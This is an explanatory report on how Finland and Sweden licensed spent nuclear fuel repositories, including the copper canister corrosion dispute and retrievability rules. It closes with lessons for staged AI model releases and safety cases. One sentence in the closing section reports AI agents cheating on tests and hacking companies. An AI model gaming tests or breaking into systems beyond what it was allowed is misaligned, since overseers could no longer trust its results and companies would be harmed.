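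But updating the safety case after a few years would make sense even if STUK had been satisfied on every point. Nobody has ever run such a facility, so a safety case written before the first canister goes in cannot include experience of operating it. Antti Tynkkynen, who managed STUK's oversight of Posiva, said that operation would give the first experience of how the plans and systems work in practice, and that Posiva should use it to improve safety where necessary.

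Confidence in STUK's verdict should depend on whether analysis settled the uncertainties or STUK deferred some of them. If STUK deferred some, Posiva may bury the first fuel before anyone knows roughly how much they could affect the result. STUK concluded that the facility met the legal requirements, so it is unlikely to have deferred any uncertainty that it thought could cause the facility to exceed the limits.

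The long delay is also some evidence of STUK's independence. The government could not license the facility without a favourable opinion from STUK, and the ministry accepted each extension rather than pressing for an answer. STUK could clearly delay a project on which Posiva had spent decades. It is harder to know whether STUK could have refused the project outright, since asking for more documents was always an easier option.

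### What the operating licence allows

The licence lets Posiva dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel from the Olkiluoto and Loviisa plants. This is 2,500 tonnes less than in the 2012 application, which had allowed for the fourth Olkiluoto reactor. World Nuclear News lists the other main terms:

- Posiva may not start operating until STUK has inspected the facility and confirmed that all the conditions for safe operation are met.
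- It must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years.
- It may handle up to 3,000 cubic metres of less radioactive waste from its own facility and its owners' plants, and dispose of up to half of that.
- It must keep the essential data on what it has buried, so that the state can have them after closure.

The licence also covers small amounts of other Finnish waste, including some from hospitals and research institutions. Demokraatti notes that Posiva is responsible for carrying out the project safely, and its owners, TVO and Fortum, for financing it. Responsibility for the fuel passes to the state once the repository is closed.

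The licence runs to the end of 2070, which is not long enough to bury all of the roughly 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 a year, so even if it started in January 2027 and worked at full speed throughout, it would have buried 2,640 by the time the licence expires. It expects disposal to continue until the 2120s, so it will need permission for roughly another half century.

In August, Posiva hoped to be ready to begin disposal by the end of 2026, but when the licence came, the company declined to give a detailed schedule. It still had to finish tests, especially underground, and STUK had to verify and approve the results.

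Posiva had drilled only test holes when STUK gave its favourable opinion, so STUK had no actual canister positions to inspect. Posiva began drilling the first hole for a spent fuel canister three weeks later, on 26 August 2026. The machine took about ten hours to bore a hole 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026). The quality of the other 3,300 or so positions will depend on how well Posiva applies its rock classification as work proceeds.

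As of 24 November, when World Nuclear News reported the first test transport to the encapsulation plant, disposal had still not begun.

### A licence with open issues

Both of STUK's approvals left Posiva with more to prove. In 2015, STUK found that Posiva could build a safe repository, provided it settled the design, proved that the parts could be installed and improved the safety case. In 2026, it found that the repository met the requirements for an operating licence, but Posiva still has to pass an inspection before it starts operating and defend its long-term safety case again within ten years.

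Some issues had to stay open when the construction licence was granted. If STUK had insisted on complete evidence in 2015, Posiva would have had to prove its rock classification in disposal tunnels that it was not yet allowed to dig. But it is also a mistake to let issues roll forward from one licence to the next because each is tolerable at the time. In its 2015 review, STUK asked for less uncertainty about the barriers, and ten years later uncertainties in the safety case were among its reasons for delay. The general problem had lasted through a whole stage of licensing, although the specific uncertainties may have changed.

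An issue left open in 2026 is also more serious than one left open in 2015, because a bad answer may now concern canisters that are already in the ground, whereas during construction it would have cost Posiva money and delayed the project. If Posiva worked at the maximum rate from January 2027, it could bury about 590 canisters, or 18 per cent of the total, before the updated safety case is due in October 2036. The real number will almost certainly be lower, because Posiva will need time to reach full speed, but it could still be several hundred.

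As with the excavation of Onkalo, it would help to know in advance what result would make STUK halt disposal. The update may also be hard to compare with the earlier safety case, because Posiva will probably write it under the new Finnish rules, which replace limits on releases with limits on dose. Unless Posiva also calculates releases the old way, a better or worse result could come from the change of rules as easily as from anything it has learned about the repository.

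## Who challenges the safety case in Sweden, and what did the copper dispute show?

SKB's main outside critics have been a scientific council that advised the government, publicly funded environmental groups, and researchers at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The KTH researchers reported that copper corrodes in oxygen-free water, contrary to standard thermodynamics. In January 2018 SSM recommended approving the repository, but the Land and Environment Court wanted more evidence on the copper canister first. The government approved the repository in 2022, and in June 2026 SKB was still waiting for SSM's permission to start digging.

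### The National Council for Nuclear Waste

The government founded the Council in 1985 and gave it a more independent position in 1992. Its last instructions came in a government directive, *Tilläggsdirektiv till Kärnavfallsrådet* (Regeringen, 2018). The Council could have a chair and up to ten other members, who together had to cover the social sciences and humanities as well as science and engineering. It had to assess SKB's applications, give its own view of each three-year research programme within nine months, and report on the state of the field every second year. It could hold hearings and, when it had the money, hire outside experts, but it could not compel SKB to act.

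As the Council was closing, it commissioned a study of its own work from the consultancy Oxford Research. *Utredning av Kärnavfallsrådet* (Grauers Berggren, Fabricius and colleagues, 2022) counted 149 publications and 29 seminars, hearings and discussions since 2009. Interviewees from the municipalities and the environmental movement called the Council's independent knowledge very valuable, while those from the industry, the authorities and the ministry were more doubtful. Most agreed that the Council was a good meeting place and raised questions that others ignored or considered settled.

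The consultants had trouble finding any concrete effect on the repository process. Their finding deserves some weight because the Council paid for the study and helped choose the interviewees. But advice can have effects that are hard to trace. When SSM reviewed SKB's 2025 research programme, it found that SKB had taken account of essentially all the comments SSM and the Council had made on the previous one.

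The Council no longer exists. In July 2022 the Social Democratic government announced that it would not extend the Council's mandate beyond the end of the year, because the repository decision had completed the Council's task. The Council asked for five more years, partly because the next government was planning new reactors, but that government refused on 3 November for the same reason as its predecessor. The Council's old website is now on the domain of MKG, an environmental group, and Kärnavfallsrådet's *About us* still describes the Council's work in the present tense.

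Closing the Council in 2022 fitted the original plan, since the directives of 1992 and 2009 both made its term depend on the government's decision. It fits less well with a stepwise process, in which many technical questions remain open after the licence is granted. Several interviewees, including municipal representatives and foreign researchers, thought Sweden would still need a similar body while SKB built the repository.

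### Environmental groups with public funding

Two groups, MKG and Milkas, specialise in reviewing nuclear waste plans for the environmental movement. *Irradiated Nuclear Reactor Fuel Management in Sweden* (Goldstick, 2019), an overview by an environmental campaigner, reports that from 2005 the state let environmental organisations use money from the Nuclear Waste Fund to take part in the consultations on the repository. The reactor owners pay into this fund by law, so they were indirectly financing some of SKB's strongest critics. Statskontoret, the agency that evaluates public spending, examined the grants in 2007 and recommended continuing them.

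In 2017 the government moved the grants to its general budget. This ended the grants' link to the industry's money, but it may also have made them less secure, since they now compete with other state spending. The funding continued until at least 2019. Both groups were still active in 2024, when they commented on SSM's draft rules for canisters, and Milkas also commented on SKB's research programme in December 2025. This does not show that they still receive public money.

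The money matters because following the case takes a lot of work. SKB's applications came to about 9,000 pages before supplements, including some 2,000 pages of overlap. SKB is also a private company, so Sweden's freedom of information law lets outsiders request what it sends to the authorities, but not its internal documents.

According to Goldstick, meetings about the repository often excluded environmental groups and the public before 2002. After that, SKB, the authorities, the municipalities and the groups met more than a dozen times in a typical year, and regular participants became known as the "nuclear family". There is little sign that this familiarity softened the groups' criticism. Every environmental organisation that took part in the 2017 court hearings opposed the application.

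### Does copper corrode without oxygen?

SKB's predecessor chose copper in the 1970s because it resists corrosion well. Once the trapped air has run out, the remaining possibility is that copper takes oxygen from the water itself and releases hydrogen:

2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

Standard thermodynamics predicts that this reaction stops after producing only a trace of hydrogen. If the hydrogen keeps escaping, more copper can react, but the amount should be tiny.

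Gunnar Hultquist of KTH began an experiment in 1986 that, according to Goldstick, showed copper corroding in oxygen-free water. SKI, the NEA's review team and *Model or Muddle?* all treated the matter as an open question between 2008 and 2014, so it was less settled than Goldstick suggests in writing that researchers in other countries eventually confirmed the result by independent methods.

A hydrogen reading does not by itself prove corrosion, because metals can absorb hydrogen during manufacture and release it later. An experimenter also needs to find a matching amount of corroded copper. Even clear proof of a reaction would not show whether it continues long enough to threaten a shell five centimetres thick.

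SKB's reassuring calculation in SR-Site depends on the equation above. In a repository, hydrogen escapes slowly through wet clay, which limits the loss of copper if two copper atoms corrode for every hydrogen molecule. A reaction that used up more copper per hydrogen molecule would raise the loss in proportion, so SKB could not use the calculation to answer critics who thought it had the wrong reaction.

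In April 2018 a group of critics that included KTH corrosion specialists and a former SSM employee sent the government an analysis of the canister problem with a far worse prediction. According to Goldstick, the group concluded that canisters might start leaking after 100 years and that most might be leaking after about 1,000. That would come close to SKB's own test case in which every canister has a hole from the first day and the dose stays above background radiation for about 10,000 years.

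To corrode evenly through five centimetres of copper in 1,000 years, a canister would have to lose an average of 0.05 millimetres a year. At that rate, a canister that spent 23 years in the Prototype Repository at Äspö should have lost about 1.15 millimetres. The deepest pits that Meroufel and colleagues found were about 0.006 millimetres, almost 200 times less. For a canister to leak after 100 years, the loss over those 23 years would have to be almost 2,000 times the depth of the pits.

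This is fairly strong evidence against rapid, uniform corrosion, but it does not rule out everything that was predicted. A metal can also crack after years of showing little damage, and that canister contained heaters instead of spent fuel, so its copper was not exposed to the fuel's radiation. The unexplained hydrogen reading from one of its copper samples is another reason for caution. SKB began retrieving the canister only in 2023, so neither SSM nor the court had these measurements in 2018.

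In its comments on the 2025 research programme, Milkas (2025) continued to raise the KTH findings and asked for a full-scale test with real spent fuel. Such a test could show fairly soon whether copper corrodes anywhere near as fast as the critics predict, and it would include the radiation missing from the tests at Äspö, but it could not demonstrate safety over a million years. A serious drawback is that SKB would have to handle fuel underground before it had shown that doing so was safe, though it could perhaps run a smaller test in a shielded laboratory.

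### One application, two reviews

SKB applied under two laws on 16 March 2011. SSM examined the application under the Nuclear Activities Act, which concerns radiation safety. The Land and Environment Court examined it under the Environmental Code, which covers effects on people and the environment more generally. Both then advised the government, which made the decision. Nobody could appeal against their advice.

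SSM and the court first held several rounds of consultation on whether the application was complete, then opened it to full public review on 29 January 2016. According to an SKB news item, SSM also told the court during this period that SKB could meet the radiation safety requirements and that the court could therefore consider the repository permissible.

The court held five weeks of hearings in September and October 2017, three in Stockholm and one in each of the host municipalities, Oskarshamn and Östhammar. It sat with six members instead of the usual four, the most the law allowed: two judges, two technical councillors and two members with special expertise. Goldstick calls it the first court anywhere to review an application for a spent fuel repository. Independent scientists argued against approval because of uncertainties in their own fields. Oskarshamn supported the plan, and Östhammar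 took no position.

SSM and the court gave their opinions on the same day, 23 January 2018. SSM recommended approval. The court accepted the site, the rock, the clay buffer, the environmental impact assessment and the plant for packing fuel into canisters, as SKB was quick to point out in *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*. But the court would find the repository permissible only if SKB showed that it would be safe in the long term despite uncertainty about how five things might affect the canister:

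- corrosion in oxygen-free water;
- pits caused by sulphide, including any contribution from the "sauna effect", in which water evaporates near the hot canister and leaves salts behind;
- stress corrosion caused by sulphide, in which chemical attack and mechanical strain together crack the metal, again including the sauna effect;
- hydrogen embrittlement, in which absorbed hydrogen makes the copper brittle;
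- the influence of radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and embrittlement.

The KTH researchers' best-known claim was therefore only one of the five. The others include ways for a canister to fail locally or by cracking, which are harder to rule out with an estimate of average copper loss. The court also asked SKB to recalculate the overall result of the safety assessment.

The court's second condition was that the government should not give permission until it was clear who would be responsible for the repository after it was sealed. SKB expected its own responsibility to end at that point. The court thought that storing the waste would still count as an activity under the Environmental Code, and that the licence holder's duties had no time limit. Östhammar did not want to take over those duties.

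### Why the answers differed

SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* attributes the disagreement partly to the two laws and their procedures. SSM grants permission in several steps and expects an updated safety analysis at each one, while the court had to say yes or no on the evidence it already had.

| | SSM | Land and Environment Court |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does SKB have the potential to meet the safety requirements? | Does the present evidence show that the repository will be safe? |
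| Research after the government's decision | Counts, because SSM will review the case again | Does not count |
| Canister | Five centimetres of copper could be an acceptable barrier, but SKB still has to demonstrate how to make, seal and test it | Significant uncertainties that SKB's conclusions do not fully take into account |
| Advice | Approve, and let SKB build only after SSM accepts a further safety report | Approve only after SKB supplies more evidence and someone settles the long-term responsibility |

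The disagreement between the court and SSM over later research probably mattered most. The court wrote that "no consideration can be given to research and development" after the government's decision. SSM took such work into account as a normal part of licensing. Two reviewers could therefore agree on what was known about copper in January 2018 and still give opposite advice.

The court's standard was stricter than SSM's but much less strict than the Stipulation Act's demand for "absolutely safe" storage. The court allowed for remaining uncertainties and asked SKB to show that the repository would comply despite them. SSM had set no specific limit on how fast the copper could corrode. This was consistent with Swedish rules, which limit the risk to people and not the loss of metal, but it left SSM and the critics without an agreed corrosion rate at which the canister would be unacceptable.

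Goldstick argues that the two opinions had much the same practical effect, because neither would have let SKB start building before it dealt with the copper question. This is true of construction but overlooks who would judge SKB's answer. If SKB answered before the government's decision, ministers and the municipalities could take the answer into account, and critics could challenge it in public. SSM, which had already recommended approval, would judge a later answer largely on its own.

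The court's approach therefore seems better for a question about the main barrier. It would not work well for all open questions, because SKB can learn some things about the rock only by digging. But research on copper does not depend on tunnels at Forsmark, so there was much less reason to postpone it.

### From the court's doubts to the government's approval

SKB said it had already planned to produce the material on the canister for its next safety report and would now finish it sooner. In effect, the court had moved that work from after the licence to before it. The court would probably have had less reason to do this without the KTH researchers and the environmental groups, since the expert authority had told it that the repository could be safe.

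The government asked SKB to respond by 30 April 2019, and SKB supplemented its application that year. The government then took nearly three more years to decide, and Östhammar gave its consent during that time. The request for evidence accounts for only a little over a year of the four years between the court's opinion and the government's approval, a modest delay for a facility that SKB expects to keep extending until the 2080s.

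On 27 January 2022, the government announced permits for the repository at Forsmark and the encapsulation plant in Oskarshamn, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant* (2022). The decision covered both laws. In April, several environmental organisations asked the Supreme Administrative Court to review it. The court found on 11 May 2023 that the decision broke no legal rule, according to Östhammar's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2023-09-12* (2023). Because the court ruled only on whether the government had acted lawfully, its judgment is not evidence about whether copper corrodes.

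The case then returned to the Land and Environment Court, which had to set conditions for a repository that the government had already found permissible. The court granted the environmental permit on 24 October 2024. One condition requires SKB to have a programme of environmental checks, and another requires it to keep up with relevant developments elsewhere, so SKB should at least learn of new research on copper.

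The permit came with an enforcement order, which let SKB start preparatory work even if the permit was appealed. It was appealed, and became final only in October 2025, when the Supreme Court let it stand, according to Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-04-28* (2026). Work had begun nine months earlier, on 15 January 2025, when Romina Pourmokhtari, the climate and environment minister, broke ground, according to SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*. SKB has since felled trees, filled in areas of water and begun building a bridge, a water treatment plant and a store for excavated rock.

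This is a much smaller commitment than a tunnel, but it follows a familiar pattern. An appeal is supposed to be able to stop a project, and that becomes a little harder after a minister has opened the building site.

### What SSM still has to decide

SKB sent SSM its preliminary safety report in January 2025. SSM had not approved it by mid-June 2026, according to Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-06-16* (2026). SKB expects to start burying fuel about ten years after approval.

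Meanwhile, in October 2024, SSM set its own detailed conditions for the canisters in *Villkor för kapslar i kärnbränsleförvaret* (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, 2024). Its main reason was that nobody can inspect a canister once it is in the ground. SKB must therefore use proven manufacturing methods or thoroughly qualify new ones, and keep traceable records of every canister. It must also establish statistically how well its tests detect faults. An accredited independent body must certify that a canister matches its specifications before SKB may use it.

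The independence of canister testing was also disputed. Swedac, the Swedish accreditation authority, wanted a fully independent laboratory to do it. SKB wanted to use its own, arguing that testing would go on daily for at least 40 years and that it would otherwise depend on a single supplier with no competitors. SSM agreed with SKB, provided that the laboratory was accredited and an independent body had qualified the testing system. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that SKB's employees may run the tests used to decide whether the company's canisters are good enough.

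These rules protect well against a badly made canister. They protect much less if the critics are right about copper, because even a flawless shell would corrode. Sweden still depends on SSM's review of the safety report to guard against that risk.

In February 2026 SSM proposed five further conditions. They cover how SKB investigates the rock and adapts the repository to it, reports on excavation, limits the construction materials left underground, and keeps information for when it seals the repository. SSM may bring them into force before it decides on the safety report, to give SKB time to prepare. In *Svar på remiss gällande villkor om program m.m. för Kärnbränsleförvaret* (Östhammars kommun, 2026), the municipality welcomed the proposals and wrote that SSM's supervision was important for its sense of security as host.

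SSM can approve a safety report with conditions. In November 2024 it approved the report for extending SFR, the existing repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark, but required SKB to submit a more detailed design before building the most demanding vault. It could similarly let SKB dig tunnels for the spent fuel repository while it waits for more evidence on the copper canister. That would keep the project moving without putting any fuel at risk, but SKB would be spending heavily on a repository whose main barrier was still in question.

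### Fewer outside reviewers

SSM invited comments on its 2024 canister rules from a fairly wide group, including MKG and Milkas. It sent the 2026 proposals only to SKB, the county administrative board and Östhammar. SSM may have consulted fewer bodies because the later proposals seemed less controversial, but they deal with how SKB will adapt the repository to the rock, which is important for safety.

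The wider consultations have also shrunk. For SKB's 2025 research programme, SSM approached about 50 organisations, ten fewer than SKI had for the 2007 programme. It received 30 replies, compared with 40 in the earlier consultation, and ten of the 30 said only that the organisation had no comments, according to *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program* (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten). Some organisations may have lost interest because the government had already chosen the method and the site. Because the Council had closed, SSM also reviewed the 2025 programme without a parallel assessment from a standing scientific committee.

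Parliament has since changed the procedure that allowed the court to disagree in 2018. A March 2026 government bill, *Prop. 2025/26:171* (Regeringen), replaces the Environmental Code's permissibility test for nuclear facilities that the government approves. An authority will examine the licence after that approval, and appeals will go mainly to the land and environment courts. The resulting amendments, *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), became law in May. Forsmark already has its government licence and environmental permit, but for a future repository, a court would probably hear the critics only after the government had approved it.

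## Why is retrieval of the fuel not required?

Neither Finland nor Sweden requires the company that builds a repository to keep the fuel retrievable. The main argument against such a rule is that a repository must stay safe with nobody looking after it, and making it easier to open could make it less safe. Finland had a retrieval rule from 1999 to 2008, but the rule never changed the design. Workers could still dig up the canisters, though the cost would rise steeply after closure.

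### Changing a decision and getting the fuel back

A government can reverse its decision on a site, a design or a licence without moving any fuel. In Finland, *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000) allowed for such a reversal. Ministers would reconsider whether the project was in the overall interest of society when deciding on the construction licence and again when deciding on the operating licence, and the decision gave Posiva no right to compensation if they refused to let it build.

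Before closure, the company could retrieve canisters while the shafts are open and it still has staff and machines on site. After closure, anyone recovering the fuel would have to dig back in, perhaps centuries later, and might know the site only from records.

A country can reverse a disposal decision without retrieving the fuel, or retrieve the fuel without reversing the decision. Finland could have abandoned Olkiluoto in 2015 without lifting any canisters, and someone might one day dig up the fuel for its energy even if nobody regretted burying it. *Teknisiä ja taloudellisia näkökohtia käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituksen palautettavuudesta* (Siltanen 2003), a literature survey from the Finnish research centre VTT, defines retrievability as only the possibility of bringing fuel back to the surface. A government can therefore require retrievability without expecting anyone to retrieve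 the fuel.

### What the rules require

In March 1999, two months before Posiva applied for Olkiluoto, the Finnish government issued safety requirements for spent fuel disposal. In *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility*, Ruokola (2000) translates the relevant clause as requiring that "retrievability of the waste canisters is maintained", in case new technology made retrieval the better option. The Finnish original, which Siltanen quotes, refers only to being able to open the repository.

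STUK took this to mean that retrieval had to be possible with reasonable resources, even after closure. It accepted that the requirement would in practice apply only while the engineered barriers still contained the radioactive material, and it insisted that measures to help retrieval should not impair long-term safety.

Posiva had not designed its repository for retrieval, but it concluded in a 1999 study that KBS-3 already allowed the fuel to be retrieved, with much the same technology as for building and running the repository. The canisters are strong and resist corrosion, tunnels in granite last a long time, and workers can reverse each step of disposal. According to Siltanen, the rule on retrieval did not change Posiva's plans and so added no cost.

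Finland's *Government Decree (736/2008) on the safety of disposal of nuclear waste* replaced the 1999 requirements on 1 December 2008. It kept the requirement not to postpone disposal unnecessarily but had no clause on retrieval. It also set the goal of making the disposal rooms difficult to enter.

Neither the decree nor STUK, which noted the omission in 2015, gave a reason for it. Siltanen describes the motives for the 1999 rule as largely political, because decision makers did not want to commit themselves irrevocably and people who were wary of disposal had asked for it to be reversible. A plausible guess is that the political need had passed by 2008, because Parliament had ratified the decision-in-principle years earlier, and that a rule that had changed nothing was easy to drop.

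Posiva still had to plan for retrieval. The decision-in-principle required it to submit a plan for reopening the repository, an account of how safe that would be and an up-to-date cost estimate before it could get a construction licence. Posiva submitted these, and in 2015 STUK concluded that workers could safely retrieve the canisters with existing methods and that keeping this option open did not endanger post-closure safety. None of the 2026 operating licence terms listed by World Nuclear News concerns retrieval.

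Sweden has no retrieval requirement either, and measures that make access easier must not weaken the barriers. But when Siltanen wrote, Sweden did expect an account of how retrieval after a first phase of disposal would work and what it would cost. SKB planned to bury about 400 canisters, assess the experience and continue only after a separate decision. This linked retrieval to a specific point when someone might want it, which seems more useful than a general promise that the repository can be opened.

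### The case against a requirement

Most objections to retrievability concern keeping a repository open, or easy to open, for a long time. They are much weaker against a rule like Finland's, which required only that retrieval be possible.

An open repository needs maintenance, ventilation, guards and money. A war, a coup or a natural disaster could lead people to abandon it before sealing it. In SKB's calculations for Forsmark, this could eventually push the dose above the limit. Keeping the tunnels open so that later generations can make the repository safer also means relying on those generations to close it.

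Leaving tunnels open can also damage the barriers. Siltanen notes that water can enter through the shafts and that oxygen corrodes metal and reacts with the rock. The tunnel walls need reinforcing as they age, and the workers who do this may receive more radiation. For similar reasons, Posiva planned to fill each disposal tunnel soon after placing the canisters, which reduces the need for grouting and reinforcement and keeps harmful substances out. STUK was willing to leave some main tunnels and shafts open for monitoring or retrieval, but Ruokola says the rooms holding the canisters should be filled without unnecessary delay.

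Making the fuel easier for a future government to retrieve would also make it easier to steal. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in weapons and lasts much longer than the penetrating radiation that makes the fuel hard to steal. STUK advised the government that burying the fuel deep in the rock was the most reasonable protection against illegal use. Posiva's design includes structures near the surface to obstruct intruders. Inspectors have to watch over the nuclear material around the clock while a repository is open, but after closure they mainly have to look for signs of digging.

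The direct cost of keeping a repository open is fairly modest. A Dutch research programme put it at 1.8 million euros a year, or about 45 million over the 25-year minimum considered in the Netherlands, excluding retrieval itself. Responsibility is a harder problem. The companies' duties normally end at closure, so a country that postpones closure indefinitely has to decide when the companies have done enough.

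One objection to providing for retrieval is that a regulator might accept a less convincing safety case because it thinks the fuel could always be taken out again. Finland's condition that retrieval must not impair safety would not prevent this, since it applies to the design of the repository and not to how strictly STUK judges the evidence. Some critics also ask why anyone would need retrieval if disposal is safe, but this objection is weaker because a good safety case can still turn out to be wrong.

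### The case for one

Supporters of retrieval argue that people in the future will probably know more than we do. They may discover a weakness in the repository, adopt stricter safety standards or find a better way to treat the fuel. One possible treatment is transmutation, which uses neutrons to turn long-lived radioactive atoms into stable or short-lived ones. In 2000, STUK held that no foreseeable innovation would remove the need to bury highly radioactive waste, so a better treatment would probably only reduce the problem.

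Retrieval is also a poor remedy for a leak, because the leak would be detected too late. According to Ruokola, it does not seem possible to monitor canisters directly in water-filled crystalline rock without impairing safety. By the time anyone could measure the escaped radioactive material, the canister would already have failed, and retrieval would be far more dangerous.

Retrieval is a much better remedy when researchers discover a mistake early. If experiments showed in 2060 that copper corrodes far faster than SKB and Posiva believe, the canisters would probably still be intact, and the Finnish repository would still be operating, with staff who had decades of experience in handling canisters. The dispute over copper makes such a discovery more than a theoretical possibility, although STUK thought it highly unlikely that anyone would retrieve fuel for safety reasons.

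STUK thought the most likely reason to retrieve the fuel was that it might become valuable. Spent fuel still contains a lot of energy, but using it would require new types of reactor, which STUK thought would be worth developing only if nuclear power grew rapidly worldwide. Siltanen also mentions the metal of the canisters and the palladium and rhodium in the fuel. If retrieval became profitable, whoever wanted the material could pay to dig it up, so its possible value is not a strong reason to make today's companies prepare for retrieval.

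The remaining argument is about consent. The present generation used the electricity, and some people think it has no right to make an irrevocable choice for later generations. In May 1999 Nirex, the British nuclear waste company, organised a panel of 10 to 15 citizens with no previous knowledge of nuclear waste disposal. They agreed unanimously that waste should remain accessible and monitored so that later generations could reconsider. The panel was small, but its members differed in political views and social background, which makes their agreement more notable. But an open repository also passes work, expense and risk to people who never agreed to take them on.

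France gives more weight to the freedom to reconsider, and its law requires deep disposal to be reversible. According to Siltanen, French plans from around 2000 included temporary plugs at the mouths of the disposal tunnels while the repository was operating. For several decades after permanent sealing, ordinary mining methods could still recover the waste, until the tunnels became too weak. The French had not yet estimated the cost, but they expected to spend money on making retrieval easier. In Finland, much of this ease of retrieval is a side effect of the strong rock and the copper canister.

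### What retrieval would take

Posiva made rough estimates in 1999, which Siltanen reports:

| When | What workers would do | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sealing the deposition hole | Lift the canister back out | A few hours | No significant extra cost |
| After sealing the tunnel | Dig out the backfill, remove the clay and lift out up to 24 canisters | A few months per tunnel | About 850,000 euros per tunnel |
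| After closing the repository | Dig back in, retrieve all the canisters and refill the tunnels | About ten years | A third to a half of the cost of building, running and closing the repository |

Retrieval from a sealed tunnel costs about 35,400 euros per canister. STUK considered loosening the clay with salt water to be sufficiently demonstrated. The retrieval test at Äspö supports this, but workers did not have to dig through a backfilled tunnel or handle real fuel.

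The ten-year estimate looks optimistic for the repository Finland has now licensed. Retrieving 3,300 canisters in ten years would mean 330 a year, more than five times the fastest rate at which Posiva plans to bury them. Heat would also be a problem. Siltanen puts the canister temperature at about 90°C some 20 years after disposal and about 65°C after 200 years, and warns that future methods may be of little use if the repository is too hot for them.

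The canisters should stay intact long enough for retrieval, since Posiva expected the copper to last at least 100,000 years. Loss of records may prevent retrieval much earlier, because nobody can retrieve the fuel without knowing where it is. The data that Posiva must preserve under its operating licence would help people locate it.

After bringing the canisters to the surface, workers would have to mill off the copper lids to reach the fuel, in a plant much like the one that sealed them, and then treat the empty canisters as radioactive waste. They would also need somewhere to store the fuel, because the existing stores at the Finnish power plants will probably be gone within a couple of decades of closure.

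A Swedish estimate from 2000 gives a better idea of the full cost. Retrieving the first 400 canisters because the repository was not performing well enough would cost 10.7 billion kronor, or about 1.14 billion euros, and burying them again would delay the programme by 25 years. That is about 2.9 million euros per canister, some 80 times the Finnish figure for a sealed tunnel. The Swedish estimate is higher because it includes interim storage, investigating another site and building a new repository there. Most of the cost of reversing disposal therefore seems to come from providing somewhere else to put the fuel.

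### The step that is hardest to undo

Each Finnish canister will be in an open hole for only a short time. The first ones will then stay in sealed tunnels for about a century, until the whole repository closes in the 2120s. At any point in that time, workers could reopen a tunnel within months.

Retrieving the roughly 590 canisters that Posiva could bury before its 2036 safety case would cost about 21 million euros at the 1999 price. If STUK had lost confidence in the repository by then, this cost alone would be no reason to leave them there, but Posiva would still have to store the fuel and find another way to dispose of it.

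A retrieval rule would add little before closure, because KBS-3 already allows retrieval then. After closure, it would make a difference only if it forced the company to keep access easier, which is what draws the strongest objections. The dispute is about whether the evidence at closure can be good enough to justify giving up cheaper retrieval. Opponents of a requirement think a country should not close a repository without such evidence, while some supporters doubt that anyone will ever have it.

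On either view, the safety case has to be strongest for the step that is hardest to undo. In line with this, the 2008 decree required an updated safety case before permanent closure. If the government also required a new reopening plan and cost estimate before closure, as it did before construction, the people deciding in the 2120s would know how much harder closure would make it to retrieve the fuel.

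## What could staged AI releases take from this process?

AI developers could copy much of what made the Finnish and Swedish reviews useful. They could fairly easily answer reviewers' criticisms in public. Introducing a licence that lists what a developer must show before its next step would be much harder, because the leading American developers do not yet need a licence and few would accept a long wait while their rivals carried on.

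Staged release means making a model available in steps, each wider or harder to undo than the last. A company might use a new model internally, then offer it to selected customers, then to everyone. Finally, it might publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so that anyone can run or alter a copy.

### How developers justify a release now

Developers write most of the safety evidence about their models themselves. A system card describes what a new model can do and how it behaved in tests, and a risk report assesses the harm it might cause. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, these documents run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Many developers also have a safety framework, a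 standing policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protection it would then need.

Outsiders check some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and has drafted templates for AI safety cases. METR, an independent non-profit, evaluates models and investigates incidents. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that this had begun by November.

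The law adds some duties. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. In the United States, individual states have acted first. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the lead sponsors of three state laws, describes recent cases of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning.

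At the federal level, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

These arrangements fall well short of the licences Posiva needed. Amodei proposed going further in June, arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

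### What AI safety cases borrow from nuclear practice

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write safety cases too, that an independent party review each case, and that a board or regulator then decide. The paper supports this partly by citing the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

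Buhl and colleagues also sketch a sample safety case, based on the argument that an AI model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. As an example threshold, they treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. SKB could calculate small probabilities because it had measurements of the rock, clay and copper, and models of how each could fail. Nobody has comparable models of how an AI system could cause a disaster, so a developer's estimate of this risk would depend mostly on judgement.

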